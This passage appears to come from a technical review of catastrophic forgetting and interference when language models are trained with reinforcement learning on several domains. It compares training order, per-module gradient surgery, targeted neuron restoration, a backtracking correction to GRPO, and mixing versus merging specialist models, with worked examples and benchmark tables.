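Forgetting is the drop in the first domain's score during the second stage. Chat fell by 6.9 points and mathematics by 1.3. Rigidity is how far the second domain's score falls below that of a model trained on that domain alone. The shortfall was 9.6 points for chat after mathematics, but only 0.9 for mathematics after chat. Points in chat and mathematics are not equivalent, because the chat score averages three tests with different scales, one of which runs from −100 to 100.

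Cai and colleagues call both effects "mode interference", although rigidity is closer to a loss of plasticity. They link rigidity to entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model that starts chat training with low entropy produces less varied answers, so it has fewer alternatives to learn from. They therefore recommend training on high-entropy domains first. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing entropy curves, and no experiment changed entropy alone.

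The length of each stage also mattered. Doubling the chat stage before two passes of mathematics gave final scores of 61.6 in mathematics and 47.2 in chat, close to those of the specialists. Also doubling the mathematics stage lowered these scores to 60.0 and 40.3.

Some apparent forgetting may be a change in how the model presents its answers. When the mathematics stage rewarded only correctness, mathematics scores dropped sharply during the chat stage that followed. Requiring a strict answer format as well as correctness prevented the drop. When training covered mathematics, chat and then instruction following, the final mathematics score was only 0.9, but the score on tests of general knowledge and logic was 35.3, about as high as with any other method. A model that had lost its ability to reason would probably have done badly on those tests too.

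Training on an equal mix of the two domains gave scores of 58.9 in mathematics and 38.0 in chat, no better than training on them in sequence. Changing the proportions did not solve the problem, because even a mix with 90% mathematics did worse at mathematics than training on mathematics alone.

### Gradient surgery

The mathematics and chat gradients often had negative cosine similarity during mixed training. Gradient surgery, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before the update.

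Suppose two domains have the gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so a small step for either one harms the other. Surgery removes from g₁ its component along g₂:

g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / |g₂|²] g₂ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

The dot product of this vector with g₂ is zero, so to first order a step along it no longer affects the second domain. The same operation turns g₂ into (0, 1). The update then uses the sum of the two new vectors, (0.5, 1.5), instead of the sum of the original gradients, (0, 1). If the dot product of the original gradients is positive or zero, surgery changes nothing.

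The next table shows the first-order improvement in each domain for a given step size.

| Combined gradient | Length | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After surgery, (0.5, 1.5) | 1.58 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After surgery, scaled to length 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Surgery helps the first domain without slowing the second only because it takes a longer step. With steps of equal length, the second domain makes less progress than it would without surgery. The new direction is a reweighting of the old gradients, since (0.5, 1.5) = 2g₁ + 1.5g₂. With two domains, surgery always produces such a reweighting, so applying it to the whole gradient amounts to adjusting the data mix and the step size at every update.

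Cai and colleagues instead apply surgery separately to each module, such as the attention or feed-forward weights of one layer. Suppose a network has two modules, which contribute +3 and −2 to the dot product. The total is +1, so whole-model surgery does nothing, although the domains conflict in the second module. If the contributions are +2 and −3, whole-model surgery alters both modules, although the domains agree in the first. In both cases, per-module surgery changes only the second module. Changing the data mix can't adjust modules separately like this, because each domain's weight in the mix is the same for every module.

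| Mixed training | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: chat | Qwen: overall | Llama: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Per-module surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 30.2 |

The overall scores, which include tests of instruction following and general ability, rose by more than 4 points on both models. Whole-model surgery accounted for almost all of this gain, and working module by module added only 0.7 points on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama. Most of Qwen's gain in chat came from one test, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. With instruction following added as a third training domain, per-module surgery beat plain mixing by 5.3 points on Llama but by only 0.4 on Qwen. Whole-model surgery did worse than plain mixing on Qwen.

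Some evidence suggests that particular modules matter. Leaving the normalization layers out of the surgery badly hurt performance in both domains, although these layers contain very few of the weights. The method adds less than three minutes to a run of about 30 hours, but it has to store a separate gradient for each domain.

### Damage that whole-model gradients miss

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. The cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients was near zero in a separate run with mixed training, but this doesn't show that the gradients were orthogonal while the mathematics score was falling.

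Later training could harm mathematics performance even when the first-order formula predicts little effect. The formula predicts little effect at the end of the mathematics stage because the gradient of the mathematics loss should be small by then. The damage then depends on curvature, or how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Suppose the loss is ½(100w₁² + w₂²) and both weights are at zero, where the gradient is zero. Moving w₁ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, but moving w₂ by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. A small change in a sensitive direction can therefore do more damage than a much larger change elsewhere.

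To find where the harm occurred, the researchers compared the 10% of neurons in each layer that training on each domain changed most. Any two domains had less than a third of these neurons in common. But mathematics and question answering shared about two thirds of their most active 10%. The researchers infer that training on question answering damaged mathematics by changing neurons that both domains use. In some early layers, training on the two domains changed the same neurons in opposite directions.

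They tested this by undoing part of the question-answering training, with no new training. They scored each neuron on its activity in both domains, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how strongly that change opposed the earlier change from mathematics training. Restoring the top-scoring 1.3% of neurons to their earlier values recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while restoring random neurons slightly lowered it. A larger intervention that covered 9.8% of units and included attention weights recovered 57% of the loss and lowered question answering by only 0.13 points.

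This is stronger evidence than a gradient cosine because it changes the suspected weights and measures accuracy. But it does not locate the damage precisely, since choosing neurons only by their shared activity recovered just as much accuracy when each layer kept the same number of restored neurons. Accuracy was also compared with random neurons only for the smaller intervention. The curvature measurements give mixed support. At the end of the mathematics stage, curvature along the selected direction was 4.5 to 7.4 times higher than along random ones, but it was negative at two of the three later checkpoints.

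In the proposed repair, 135 more updates on mathematics after the full sequence raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0 and changed the other domains' scores by at most 0.6 points. Such fast recovery suggests that much of the ability had survived, as in the early relearning experiments that French describes. The repaired model averaged 66.4 over the four domains, compared with 65.8 for a similar refresh on all four and 65.6 for mixed training from the start. These differences come from single runs, and the repaired model had also received more training, with about 1,350 total updates up to the selected checkpoints against 1,035 for the mixed model.

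A different order might have made most of the repair unnecessary. When the model learned question answering first and mathematics second, it scored 65.3 in mathematics and 63.0 in question answering, close to the specialists' 66.8 and 63.3. Yang and colleagues found the reverse. In their study, training on mathematics after science ruined performance in science, while training on science after mathematics did no harm. Differences between the studies may explain this, since the question-answering data covered more subjects than science alone, and one study started from a base model while the other started from a model already trained to reason. An order that works well for one model may therefore work badly for another.

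### Conflict between successive updates

In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing gradients at one point misses conflicts between one update and the next. They record how two successive updates change the log-probabilities of tokens in fixed answers. If the first update lowers a token's log-probability by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, the second has undone most of the first. They call this backtracking. To measure it, they multiply the fall by the rise for each such token, which gives 0.06 here, count every other token as zero, and average over all tokens.

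To test the measure, they repeated a mathematics update followed by a chat update 32 times, with different prompts. The rank correlation between backtracking and the rise in loss on separate mathematics answers was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69. For gradient conflict, the correlation was −0.19 across all the tested weights and −0.22 when measured by module, neither clearly different from zero. Each update used only two prompts, and the test covered just 2.5% of the model's weights. The loss was measured on the model's own answers, whether right or wrong, so a rise could mean that a wrong answer had become less likely.

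Their training method weights one domain more heavily than the others at each update. For every token in that domain's answers, it compares the current log-probability with the one before the last update. If the token has become less likely, the method subtracts a small amount from its GRPO advantage, and it subtracts most from the tokens whose log-probability fell most. It scales these corrections so that their standard deviation is 3% of the advantages' standard deviation. Training then continues as in ordinary GRPO.

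This is almost the opposite of Tang and Berseth's churn penalty, because it discourages returning to earlier outputs. Like that penalty, it applies whether or not the last change was right.

The researchers trained two models on equal amounts of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The table gives the average over the four domains.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
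| No reinforcement learning | 42.8 | 22.4 |
| Plain mixed GRPO | 43.0 | 35.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| Per-module surgery | 45.6 | 32.7 |
| One Step, One Lead | 48.2 | 37.4 |

On the larger model, more than 90% of the new method's gain over plain GRPO came from code, where the score rose from 26.0 to 45.3. Instruction following got slightly worse. On the smaller model, an ordinary KL penalty did almost as well as the new method.

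The ablations, all on the smaller model, raise doubts about robustness. The rotating lead alone scored 36.0, so the correction added 1.4 points. When the researchers kept the correction but weighted all domains equally, the average fell to 18.2, below the untrained model's score. With random corrections, it was 18.4. Lin and colleagues conclude that both parts of the method are necessary. But plain GRPO, which has neither part, scored 35.1, so the results also show that a small correction applied in the wrong way can ruin training.

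### Other data mixes and separate models

The four studies measured different things, so their explanations can all be partly right. Two domains may conflict in some modules at one moment, while the accumulated changes from a whole training stage do damage through curvature. Results on the same remedy are harder to reconcile. Per-module surgery helped both models in the original study, but in tests by Lin and colleagues it did worse than plain GRPO on the smaller model.

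| Study | What it measured | Remedy | Other data mixes tested | Merging of separate models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy after each order | A better order, or mixing | Equal mix only | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Domain gradients at the same weights | Per-module surgery | Plain mixing at 1:9 and 9:1 | Plain averaging only |
| *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* | Changes over a whole stage | Short refresh | Equal mix, and a refresh on all domains | No |
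| Lin and colleagues | Token probabilities over two updates | Correction to GRPO | Equal mix only | No |

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixing with merging in much more detail. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, gave it supervised training on 14 million examples, then used GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. They trained one model on a mixture for 1,000 updates. They also trained five specialists for 400 updates each and merged them in several ways. Computing time is given below in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one processor used for one hour.

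| Model | Average over nine tests | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Specialists merged by distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |
| Specialists merged by TIES | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Specialists merged by plain averaging | 53.7 | 15,779 |

In distillation, a single model learns to imitate each specialist on that specialist's domain. TIES combines the specialists' weights directly, dropping small changes and keeping only those whose signs agree. Plain averaging is much worse, probably because it dilutes what each specialist has learned. If only one of five specialists has changed a weight, averaging leaves a fifth of the change.

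In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, the merged Qwen model scored only 6.9 in chat. They merged by plain averaging, so the result does not show that surgery is better than a good merging method.

The mixed model also matched or beat the specialists in most domains, although it had about half as many updates per domain. It scored 81.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics specialist, and lost about 2 points on each of the two code tests. The paper concludes that there was little interference between domains, but it bases this on average accuracy, which can hide losses on individual problems.

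The supervised training may explain why mixing worked so well here, because it covered all the main domains before reinforcement learning began. French reported that broad earlier training protected small networks from catastrophic interference. Leaving open-ended chat out of the reinforcement learning may also have helped, since chat performance fell the most in the sequential experiments by Cai and colleagues.
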